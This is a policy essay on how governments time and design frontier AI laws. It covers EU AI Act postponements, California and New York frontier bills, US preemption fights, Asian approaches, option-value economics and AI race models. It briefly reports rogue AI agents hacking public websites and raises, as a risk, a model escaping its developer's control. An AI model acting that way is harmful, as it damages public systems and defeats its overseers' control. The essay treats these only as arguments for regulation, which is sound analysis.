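| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on sale |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, as in hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
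| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The official reason, given in the opening paragraphs of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that were supposed to supervise companies. Standards matter in product law because a company that follows an official one can presume that it complies. Without a standard, the company has to guess what the law means by, for instance, an "appropriate level of accuracy", and hope that the regulator agrees.

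There is good evidence that these problems were real. Armangau, in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, quotes the head of the TIC Council, which represents the independent companies that assess compliance. She said many countries had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming authorities and the system could not fully function without them. Her members stood to earn money from assessments once the duties applied, so they had no obvious interest in exaggerating the problem.

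Late standards explain only part of the amendment. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), another parliamentary briefing, reports the Commission's estimate that its proposal would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would come from relaxing a duty to make sure that staff understood AI. That duty had applied since February 2025 and did not depend on the missing standards. Changing the timetable for high-risk uses would save between €68 million and €204 million. The Commission did not assess the proposal's impact separately because it considered the changes technical.

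Competitiveness explains these other changes better. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the European economy criticised excessive regulation, and EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution" that November. In February 2025 the Commission promised to cut burdens on business. It again described the amendment as part of that effort when it welcomed the deal in May 2026, in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (European Commission, 2026). So the Commission was already looking for rules to relax, and the missing standards gave it a strong argument for relaxing these.

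The influence of foreign pressure is harder to assess. Meyer (2025), in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, shows that by March 2025 lawmakers who had helped shape the Act were worried about American lobbying. The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025), a Financial Times story, quotes a senior EU official saying that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the Act. It also reports fears that the White House might retaliate over trade or cut off help to Ukraine.

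However, the amendment does not look much like a response to that pressure. Most of the leading model developers are American, and the EU left their duties in place. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, wanted a higher computing threshold for models with "systemic risk", and complained in November 2025 that the proposal did not provide one. After the May deal, its European branch still complained that the package did little to reduce the practical burden, according to Taylor Wessing. The delay helps American companies that sell hiring software, but it also helps European banks and manufacturers. Washington may have had more influence over how strictly the Commission enforces the Act, which would not show in the amendment's wording.

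The official reason probably explains why the EU postponed these particular duties, and concern about competitiveness probably explains why it reopened the law and added other relief. American pressure may have made both decisions easier, but there is little evidence that it determined the result.

### The duties that stayed

The EU did not postpone any of the main duties on general-purpose models. Since August 2025, providers have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The original Act already gave providers until August 2027 to comply for models on sale before August 2025.

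These duties did not need the missing product standards, because developers could rely on a code of practice that experts wrote in about a year. Both sets of rules belonged to the same law and faced the same political pressure, but the EU postponed the set that depended on the standards. This comparison is better evidence for the official reason than the regulation's own explanation.

The final dates support it less well. Niestadt reports that the Commission first proposed to start the high-risk duties six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards or other compliance tools were ready, and no later than December 2027 and August 2028. The Council and the Parliament turned those deadlines into fixed start dates, as the CCIA had asked. Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily, but the duties will no longer start sooner if the standards are finished early. If the standards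 are ready in 2027 and governments still ask for another delay, the official reason will be much harder to believe.

### California and New York: what the governors removed

California's legislature passed a strong frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, to hire outside auditors every year and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. After winning some amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

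Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, mainly because it selected models by their size and cost. He argued that a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at large ones could give the public a false sense of security. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended more disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, put many of those ideas into SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

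SB 53 still selects models by the amount of computation used to train them, which is close to what the governor had objected to. Wiener had dropped the duty to hold back a dangerous model, the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audits from the vetoed bill. The veto message, read literally, called for a better threshold, so it was a poor guide to what had to change. The objection may still have been sincere, because a badly drawn threshold does less harm when the duties attached to it are light.

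New York's bill changed in a similar way. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to a rewrite that followed California's approach and dropped the ban.

### The fight over preemption

If each state writes its own AI law, a developer may face dozens of different sets of rules. Developers have therefore asked Congress for preemption, a national law that overrides state ones. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

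The ban would also have affected state laws on child safety, deepfakes and the imitation of singers' voices, which had Republican defenders, and it offered the states no federal law to replace their own. The vote therefore does not show that 99 senators favoured regulating frontier models.

President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list those it considered too burdensome. The order also put some federal broadband money at risk for states that had laws on the list. Congress can override a state statute and a court can strike one down, but a president can't repeal one, so the order worked mainly as a threat. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month, and California's law took effect on 1 January.

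In 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft AI bill. It drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported in June. On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the act would set uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and risk assessment, to avoid differing state rules. Developers would accept audits, which neither California nor New York requires, in return for a single set of rules.

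Uniform standards were a risk for the states because they can act as a ceiling. If the federal duties turned out to be weak, California could not add stronger ones. The alternative is a floor, a national minimum that states may exceed, and by early December the bill had moved in that direction. Transformer (2026), a newsletter on AI policy, reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Trahan's revised version would not override stronger state laws. The revision also sets no binding federal safety standards.

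### What changed in Washington

AI incidents put the subject on the agenda in September 2026 and gave supporters of regulation better arguments. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal demanded a vote on their AI bill, citing swarms of rogue AI agents that had hacked into public websites. Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had also just gone public with fears about their companies' products. But the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, who controlled the timetable, signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), but none had reached the House floor.

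Public opinion favored regulation, but it had for some time. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast. The Pew Research Center had already found in 2023 that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI. Because this concern was not new, it can't by itself explain why a bill changed between July and December.

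The November elections better explain the revision. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. In July, a Democrat who wanted federal duties needed Republican leaders to allow a vote, and preemption was the obvious offer. Trahan now has less reason to give up California's law in exchange for a vote. This is an inference from the timing, and the revision may have had other causes.

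In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes in the elections outside some local races and ballot measures, though candidates backed by the industry's campaign groups did poorly. A federal law would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, and preemption could easily return as a condition of his signing.

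### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act, which it passed in December 2024. The Act supports the AI industry but also requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, label some of its output, and manage risks in "high-impact" fields such as health care and lending. Developers of models trained with the most computing power have extra safety duties. Unlike the EU's Act, the Korean law does not ban any use of AI.

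The highest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. That is very little for a large developer, so the current suspension of fines makes more sense as help for smaller companies that don't yet know what the law requires. Unfinished standards were a problem in both South Korea and the EU, but South Korea kept the duties in force and suspended the fines, while the EU postponed the duties. Korean companies have to start complying now, and the government can learn from early mistakes before fining anyone. Members of the National Assembly introduced amendments last summer, which suggests that the law is still far from settled.

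Japan's government chose to promote AI because it thought the country was falling behind in using and investing in it. Its AI promotion act passed in May 2025, three months after the cabinet sent the bill to parliament, and took full effect that September. The act set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and required a national plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved. The act tells companies to cooperate but sets no fine for refusing. If a company ignored the government, ministers would have to rely on other laws or on the company's fear of bad publicity.

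The Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and other agencies have written separate rules for particular services. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, rules on synthetic media and generative AI in 2023, and rules on labels for AI-generated content in 2025. China's government put a general AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it off the 2025 plan. Late in 2025, the national legislature instead added an article on AI to the existing Cybersecurity Law.

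China's method is fast. The regulator published its draft on generative AI in April 2023, and the final rules applied from 15 August, whereas the EU took more than three years to get from a proposal to a law in force. The Chinese agencies also softened the draft, for example by exempting systems that companies do not offer to the public. That exemption makes the rules a poor template for a frontier law, because a developer can run a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it. The rules also serve political control by requiring generated content to uphold "core socialist values". A democracy could copy the speed by giving a regulator power to write detailed rules, but its legislature would have to decide how much of that power to hand over.

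### What these designs give a government, and what they cost

When a broad bill fails, a narrower one can still pass. California had a frontier law in force fifteen months after the 2024 veto, and by then New York had agreed to copy it. To pass the narrower law, lawmakers dropped the duties that developers most disliked, which were also the ones most likely to stop a dangerous release. Adding them back later may be difficult, because opponents can say that the state already has an AI law and should wait to see how it works. A sponsor can make it easier to restore them by writing a review date into the narrow bill and naming the evidence that would justify stronger duties.

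Legislators have also found it easier to make developers disclose information than to forbid them from doing things. Disclosure costs a company relatively little and gives officials information they would need to write stricter rules later. But a company can publish a poor safety plan, follow it faithfully and comply with the law. The government then knows about a danger but may have no power to act on it, which is a worse political position than not knowing. Disclosure makes most sense as a first step if an official is assigned to read what companies file and has the power to ask questions.

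The EU is a partial exception, since its first duties to apply were bans. The amendment that postponed so much also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Such a ban is easier to pass because the victims are identifiable and few companies want to defend the product in public. Frontier risks are harder to legislate on because the worst harms have not happened yet, and a model that might help an attacker is also useful to millions of customers. Legislatures may still take years to agree on when a developer must hold back a model, even if they can ban an abusive image app quickly.

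Postponing duties after a law has passed gives a government time to finish the standards and appoint the regulators it promised. It also keeps the law in place, which may matter if the alternative is repeal. But it rewards companies that stay unprepared and bet on a delay. A firm that hired compliance staff in 2025 to meet the August 2026 deadline spent money that such a rival saved, and next time more firms will make the same bet. South Korea's suspension of fines rewards these companies less, because those that ignore the duties are still breaking the law.

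A legislature that expects its standards to be late can write the original law so that the duties start a set number of months after the standards appear, and no later than a final date. The Commission proposed this for the AI Act only in November 2025, nine months before the fixed deadline, when companies had already spent more than a year preparing for it.

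## Deciding when to legislate

A legislature that knows roughly what it wants in an AI law still has to decide whether to pass it now or later. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why this is hard in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, a government could control it fairly easily but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become "costly and slow". In 1908, to use his example, it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

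Frontier AI makes it harder both to learn enough before legislating and to legislate while control is still possible. Developers replace their best models within months, so a government that studies this year's models before legislating will regulate different ones. A government can also lose control of a model suddenly, when its developer releases the weights publicly.

Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work. He thought governments could do a good deal about the dilemma, for instance by keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct. For an AI law, this means worrying less about getting the first version right and more about making it easy to change.

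*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts who advised the state's governor after his 2024 veto, warned that early choices shape later ones and that the chance to set up good rules may not last. But passing a weak law early can use up that chance. In October 2026 Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that passing it could forestall stronger regulation.

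### The value of waiting

When a decision is hard to reverse and better information is on its way, keeping the choice open has some value, which economists call option value. This can make waiting sensible. *The value of waiting*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, applies this idea to AI bills. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) used the same argument when it advised the White House to rely on existing laws while gathering evidence.

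The effect can be large. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a government should adopt a policy as soon as the harm it prevents is worth more than the policy costs. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, studied pollution rules whose costs nobody could recover. In the simplest version of his model, the government should wait until the harm reaches *γ/(γ − 1)* times the ordinary level. If the harm has no upward trend, then

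*γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)*

where *r* is the discount rate and *σ* is the yearly volatility of the harm's estimated cost. With a discount rate of 4% and volatility of 20%, *γ* is 2, so the policy's benefits should be worth twice its cost before the government acts. With volatility of 40%, they should be worth about 3.7 times the cost.

However, the harm in this version builds up gradually while the government watches. Pindyck also explains that damage can be irreversible, which makes early action more valuable than ordinary analysis suggests. Economists had already made this point in the 1970s. The unrecoverable cost of a policy works in the opposite direction, and Sims notes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that it often matters more than the irreversible damage.

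That finding may not carry over to AI. The sunk costs in the environmental models are things like scrubbers on power stations and scrapped machinery. A testing duty mostly uses staff time and computing power, which a developer can move to other work if the legislature repeals the duty. But a developer cannot regain control of a model once it has been stolen or published. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) uses climate change to show that waiting can be best when learning is fast and the harm slow, but that early action gains value when learning is slow and a sudden, irreversible change could come quickly. Frontier AI looks more like the second case, although nobody has measured how fast governments learn about it.

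Postponing a law does not always preserve a real option, either. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, repeats an older warning that a real option requires a credible right to act later, a limit on losses in the meantime, and a genuine decision at the end. A government that postpones a bill without saying what would make it act, as Britain's did, does not meet the third condition. If developers could publish dangerous models during the delay, it also does not meet the second.

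### What waiting teaches

"Waiting" can mean delaying the law or delaying the technology, and the best-known economic model in this area supports only delaying the technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2023) models an economy in which every industry can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, in which case some industries will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology has become. Society learns about this risk only as time passes, because each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming.

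Under these assumptions, the best path is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up later. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and the danger takes an average of 20 years to appear. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. A more productive technology should spread more slowly because it would do more damage and a short delay matters less when growth is fast. Unregulated companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A temporary ban on the most dangerous uses can be better than no regulation.

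This model doesn't support delaying a law in order to learn while companies adopt AI as fast as they like. It also implies that a government would learn very little in a year. Under the model's learning formula, one disaster-free year lowers the estimated danger from 20% to about 19%, and it takes twenty such years to bring it down to about 8%. These figures are illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman say the true ones are hugely uncertain.

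Gans (2024) replied in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that people often discover harms only by using a technology. As an invented example, suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 30% chance that it also does damage of 4. Full use in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, but it reveals whether the technology is harmful. If society can then abandon a harmful technology, the second period has an expected value of 0.7, or 0.63 after a 10% discount, which more than makes up for the expected loss in the first. If society can't abandon it, Gans finds that caution is again warranted, though some early use may still be worthwhile.

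The disagreement therefore depends on how society learns about a risk and whether it can undo the results. People find out that a chatbot gives poor medical advice by using it, and the company can then fix the chatbot. But use is a bad way to find out whether a model can escape its developer's control, because an escape might be impossible to undo.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both over time and through use, and assume that the developer knows at least as much as the regulator. They prove that the policy with the best worst-case result is a cap on how far the technology can scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. It is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. This favours passing a law early and keeping its limits adjustable. The proof assumes that the regulator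 can measure scale and enforce the cap, which would be hard for a new agency.

Time can also help because researchers use it to make models safer, but how much it helps depends on how productive their work is. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator that promises both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay development by no more than a year, so that development takes at most 30 months. In Gan's scenario, which uses forecasters' judgments, the developer must devote the equivalent of at least 17.2 months of its full computing power to safety research to keep the final model under the cap. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises, and the regulator has to write the rule without knowing how productive the research will be.

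When a government is waiting to learn more before it legislates, an adviser can ask how it will get the information. Developers already have some of it in test results and incident logs, and the government will need to require them to report it, because waiting won't make it available.

### An invented timing calculation

Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, discuss break-even analysis as a way to judge AI rules whose costs and benefits are too uncertain for ordinary methods. The analyst picks one unknown and works out the value at which the decision would change. The figures in the following example are invented.

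A serious AI incident has a 3% chance of happening each year and would cost £40 billion. A law would prevent 30% of that expected harm, so each year with the law is worth 3% × £40 billion × 30%, or £0.36 billion. But legislators who act now have a 50% chance of drafting the law badly, which would cost £1 billion. Waiting a year would lower that chance to 30%, and the reduction of 20 percentage points is worth £0.2 billion. Acting now is therefore better by £0.16 billion. Waiting would be better if the yearly chance of an incident were below about 1.7%, which is £0.2 billion ÷ (£40 billion × 30%).

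If a clause that makes the law easy to revise halves the harm from bad drafting, the break-even chance falls to about 0.8%. Other changes move it further.

| Change to the example | Acting now is better if the yearly chance of an incident is above |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7% |
| A revision clause halves the cost of bad drafting | 0.8% |
| The law prevents 10% of the harm instead of 30% | 5% |
| The incident would cost £400 billion | 0.17% |
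| Waiting lowers the chance of bad drafting only to 45% | 0.4% |
| Complying for the extra year costs £0.1 billion | 2.5% |
| The wait lasts three years, with no further gain in drafting | 0.6% |

Nobody knows how likely an incident is, because there is no long record of comparable events, or what share of the harm a law would prevent, because the laws for frontier developers are too new. Any figure for the cost of an incident is a guess with a very wide range. Officials can estimate the cost of complying more reliably by asking developers and checking their answers against compliance costs in California. To estimate how much waiting would improve the drafting, they can list the questions they expect to answer in the next year and ask which clauses the answers would change. If few clauses would change, the drafting gain is small.

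The example also leaves out the possibility that a badly drafted law would prevent less harm for as long as it stays in force, which favours waiting if the legislature is slow to correct mistakes. It also ignores that the chance of an incident may rise as models improve, which favours legislating sooner. The calculation can't settle the question, but on the original figures, a minister who prefers to wait has to think that the yearly chance of an incident is below 1.7%, and others can fairly ask for the reasons behind that estimate.

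### Commencement lag

If a law takes effect 18 months after it passes, a law passed today protects people from month 18, and the same law passed a year from now protects them from month 30. Waiting a year therefore leaves people without the law's protection between months 18 and 30, and any estimate of the harm from waiting should use the risk from the AI models of that period.

Those models will be considerably better. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it rises 21 points in 18 months. If a legislature had passed a law in mid-December 2024, the top model at the time would have been OpenAI's o1, with a score of about 143. If a duty in that law had taken effect 18 months later, the top model would have been Claude Fable 5, with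 a score of about 162. That gain is larger than the one from GPT-4, released in March 2023, to o1. The index measures general ability rather than danger, so it can't show whether a particular risk grew as quickly.

Some duties stay useful longer than others. Reporting serious incidents makes sense for almost any model, but a list of tests in the statute may be out of date before anyone has to run them. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping. The personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once.

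Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid heavy rules for now but spend freely on expertise, secure testing and flexible legal powers, because these take years to build. This is good advice even for people who want a strict law soon, since the lag is long partly because the regulator doesn't exist yet, and a government can hire testers while the bill is still in committee. The argument is weaker as a case for putting off every duty on developers, because even a well-staffed agency may not know when to act if developers don't have to give it information.

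### Ways to soften the choice

Legislators can pass a law early without settling every detail. They can do this in several ways, and each tends to fail differently.

Staged commencement starts the simple duties first and gives companies and officials longer to prepare for the rest. The later stages may never take effect, or their dates may keep moving, as with the EU's high-risk duties. Signs of delay appear well before the deadline, such as standards that haven't been drafted or a regulator with no staff, so a legislature can require a public progress report halfway through each waiting period.

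A capability trigger ties a duty to what a model can do, such as give expert help with a biological weapon, instead of to a date. It deals with fast progress better than any fixed date, if somebody can measure the capability. Gan points out that enforcing a cap on risk would require outside assessors to judge the risk itself, whereas a rule about computing power requires only records of how a developer used it. A developer may also test half-heartedly and stay below the trigger. Officials should suspect this if outside testers keep getting stronger results than the developer did, or if the developer's models repeatedly score just below the trigger. A fixed backstop date helps if no usable test appears.

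Delegated rule-making lets an agency fill in a law's details and update them without a new statute. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July version of the American bill gave a new official 180 days to write three sets of rules. The official could also raise the thresholds that decide which developers the law covers. The summary mentions no power to lower them, so Congress would probably have to act again if a cheaper model became dangerous.

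Delegation also fails when the agency can't keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a proposed framework under which a US government body, CAISI, would evaluate models before release. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish on time. Early signs that an agency is falling behind include missed rule-making deadlines and a growing share of models released because an evaluation deadline passed.

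A review date makes officials look at the law again after, say, two years. The review can fail because nobody has to respond to the report, so the law stays as it was, or because no one collected the data the reviewers need. The statute can prevent some of this by listing the data to be collected from the start and requiring ministers to either propose amendments or explain publicly why none are necessary.

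An expiry date goes further, because the law lapses unless the legislature renews it. This puts pressure on legislators, but it also lets opponents end the law just by blocking renewal. Developers may stop investing in compliance as the date approaches, and repeated short extensions with no changes are a sign that nobody is reconsidering the law. An expiry date makes most sense for the part of a law that legislators trust least. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that would have put one on its override of state laws. The states would have got their powers back automatically unless the override's supporters persuaded Congress to renew it.

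A law can cover the gap before its other duties apply by granting emergency powers from the first day. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft called the SAFE AI Act, under which the commerce secretary's power to halt a dangerous model would take effect almost immediately, although most of the other measures would start after 18 months. But the secretary may not learn of a danger in time, because regular testing won't have begun. If every order follows a news story, the secretary has too little information. Incident reporting should therefore start on the same day as the emergency powers.

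A government could also misuse an emergency power to punish a company it dislikes. The July version of the FRONTIER Act limited this risk by making provisional orders expire after 45 days and final ones after 90. It also required a new finding for each renewal and gave a right to challenge orders in court. If the government repeatedly renewed orders on weak evidence, or often lost in court, that would be a sign of abuse.

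### What an uncertain date does to a developer

A developer planning its safety spending has to guess which duties will apply and when. It can easily reverse some spending, such as hiring an outside evaluator for one model, but it can't recover most of the money spent on rebuilding a data centre to protect models from theft. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains that companies are especially sensitive to risk when they can't recover an investment, which is why stable and credible policy matters so much for such investments. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* adds that a company can respond to uncertainty by waiting or by paying for a small trial. A developer facing a vague promise of a law will probably run a few pilot evaluations but hold off on rebuilding its data centre.

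Suppose, again with invented figures, that a secure testing facility costs £50 million if the developer builds it in good time and £70 million if it has to rush after a law passes. If the facility has no other use, building now is cheaper on average only if the chance of the law is above 50/70, or about 71%. At 60%, a sensible company waits. If the law then takes effect soon after it passes, the company rushes the work or asks for a postponement. A developer that values the facility for its own sake may build it anyway, but will find it harder to justify the expense to investors while its rivals wait.

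The prospect of a rule can change behaviour too. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible. So an undecided government may get some of the drawbacks of regulation without the protection. American developers face added uncertainty because federal AI policy has relied mainly on executive orders and guidance. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* points out that these can shift with each election.

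Developers can often plan better for a definite duty that starts in 18 months than for an uncertain one that starts in six. A legislature that isn't ready to settle the details can still set the start date and say which kinds of duty will apply. It can also promise that testing and security work done before then will count towards compliance, so developers have less reason to wait for the final text.

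## Testing whether light rules cause a race: what the models say

A developer that expects no binding rules for a while still has to decide how careful to be, and its rivals face the same choice. Many supporters of regulation fear that light rules make this competition dangerous. Their argument goes like this:

1. The first developer to reach some goal earns much more than the others.
2. Safety work takes time.
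3. Under a light regulatory stance, nobody enforces a minimum of safety work.
4. So careful developers either lose to careless ones or become careless themselves.

In this argument, the prize for being first creates the pressure to cut back on safety, and light rules leave that pressure unchecked. This is a weaker claim than "light rules cause a race", because a country without an AI law would have no such race if being first were worth little. Mathematical models can show how large the prize and the risks must be before careful developers lose out, but not whether real AI companies are in that position.

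### More teams and better-informed teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early model that later papers on AI races often cite. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

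If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ/(en)*, or full safety if that is above 1. *n* is the number of teams, and *e* is their "enmity", which runs from 0 (they don't mind a rival succeeding) to 1 (they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster). When *μ* and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

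If every team knows the others' capabilities, these figures rise to 67% and 83%. The most capable team always wins in this version, but the smaller its lead, the less careful it can be, and a close rival forces it to give up nearly all its safety work. Extra teams make a disaster more likely, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Extra teams then make a disaster less likely, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

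### A race between careful and careless developers

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, used a different model to ask when a safety rule would leave developers better off. In its simplest form, two developers compete as follows:

- A careful developer moves at speed 1. A careless one skips safety work and moves at speed *s*, which is above 1.
- The first to complete a fixed number of steps wins the prize. Developers that finish together share it.
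- A developer that is careless throughout loses everything with probability *r*.
- Developers tend to copy whichever approach earns more, and occasionally one experiments with the other approach.

The full model also includes income during the race and the direct cost of safety work, but neither affects the results when the prize is large enough.

Han and colleagues count earnings per round. Suppose the prize is worth 1 for each round that a careful developer needs to win it. A careless winner finishes sooner, so it earns *s* per round if it avoids disaster. The average earnings are:

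| | Against a careful rival | Against a careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | ½ | 0 |
| Careless developer | (1 − *r*)*s* | (1 − *r*)*s*/2 |

Developers as a group are better off if all are careful when

*½ > (1 − r)s/2*, which means *r > 1 − 1/s*.

Competition may still favour carelessness. To find out which approach spreads, Han and colleagues compare what each one earns against an even mix of careful and careless rivals. In a large population, the approach that earns more in this comparison is the likelier one to take over. Carefulness does so when

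*½ + 0 > (1 − r)s + (1 − r)s/2*, which means *r > 1 − 1/(3s)*.

If skipping safety makes a developer 50% faster, *s* is 1.5 and the two thresholds are about 33% and 78%, which match the paper's figures. At a risk of 50%, for example, two careful developers earn 0.5 each, while two careless ones earn 0.375 each. But a careless developer earns 0.75 against a careful rival, which gets nothing, so carelessness spreads even though it leaves everyone worse off.

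The more developers there are, the more likely it is that a careless one wins. With five developers, the threshold for competition to select safety rises to 94%, while the threshold at which safety is better for the group stays at 33%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more firms make a race more dangerous. In its model, dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race towards artificial general intelligence even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. Mergers could reduce this pressure, but they would leave customers with fewer suppliers.

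### When a rule helps and when it does harm

The two thresholds divide the model into three zones. With *s* at 1.5, they are:

| Risk of disaster | Better for developers as a group | What competition selects | A rule requiring safety is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Carelessness | Carelessness | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Carefulness | Carelessness | Needed |
| Above 78% | Carefulness | Carefulness | Unnecessary |

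Han and colleagues call the low-risk zone the "innovation zone". A rule there would be over-regulation in their sense, because it would force developers to go slowly when they would gain more by accepting the risk.

That conclusion depends heavily on counting earnings per round. With no risk, two careless developers earn 50% more per round only because they finish sooner. If we count the prize per race instead, two careful developers each get half of it, and two careless ones each get (1 − *r*)/2. Safety is then better at any risk above zero, and the innovation zone disappears. Counting per round makes sense if an early finish lets people enjoy the benefits sooner or lets developers start another project. It makes less sense for a single prize that would be worth as much a year later.

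The innovation zone is also small when safety work takes little time. If safety work adds six weeks to a project that would otherwise take a year, *s* is about 1.12 and the thresholds are roughly 10% and 70%.

A rule may be needed even in the high-risk zone. If every rival is careless, a developer that switches to safety never wins the prize, so it has no incentive to switch even at a risk of 90%. Carefulness spreads in the model because some developers experiment, and careful developers do well when they meet each other. An industry of three or four companies could stay careless for a long time, and a rule might get them all to change at once.

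When the finish of a race is distant, ordinary income matters more than the prize. A developer can then start out careful and copy any rival that becomes careless, and this threat discourages carelessness. In the paper's example, each round's market is worth 4 and safety costs 1. If nobody detects careless developers, this strategy beats carelessness once the risk is above 25%, although the group would do better by being careless at any risk up to 50%. Han and colleagues conclude that governments may need to encourage risk-taking in such cases. Anyone who cites their model in favour of a safety rule therefore has to argue that the finish is near and the prize matters more than ordinary income. That isn't obvious for frontier developers, which earn substantial revenue from each generation of models.

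### How large a fine would have to be

A fine can make safe behavior spread among developers in the zone where a rule is needed. The following calculation extends Han and colleagues' model and does not come from their papers.

Let *f* be the expected fine as a share of the prize, meaning the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A careless developer faces this fine once per race, whether or not it suffers a disaster. Its races are shorter, so the fine costs it *fs* per round. Competition now selects safety when

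*½ > 3(1 − r)s/2 − 2fs*, which means *f > (3(1 − r)s − 1)/(4s)*.

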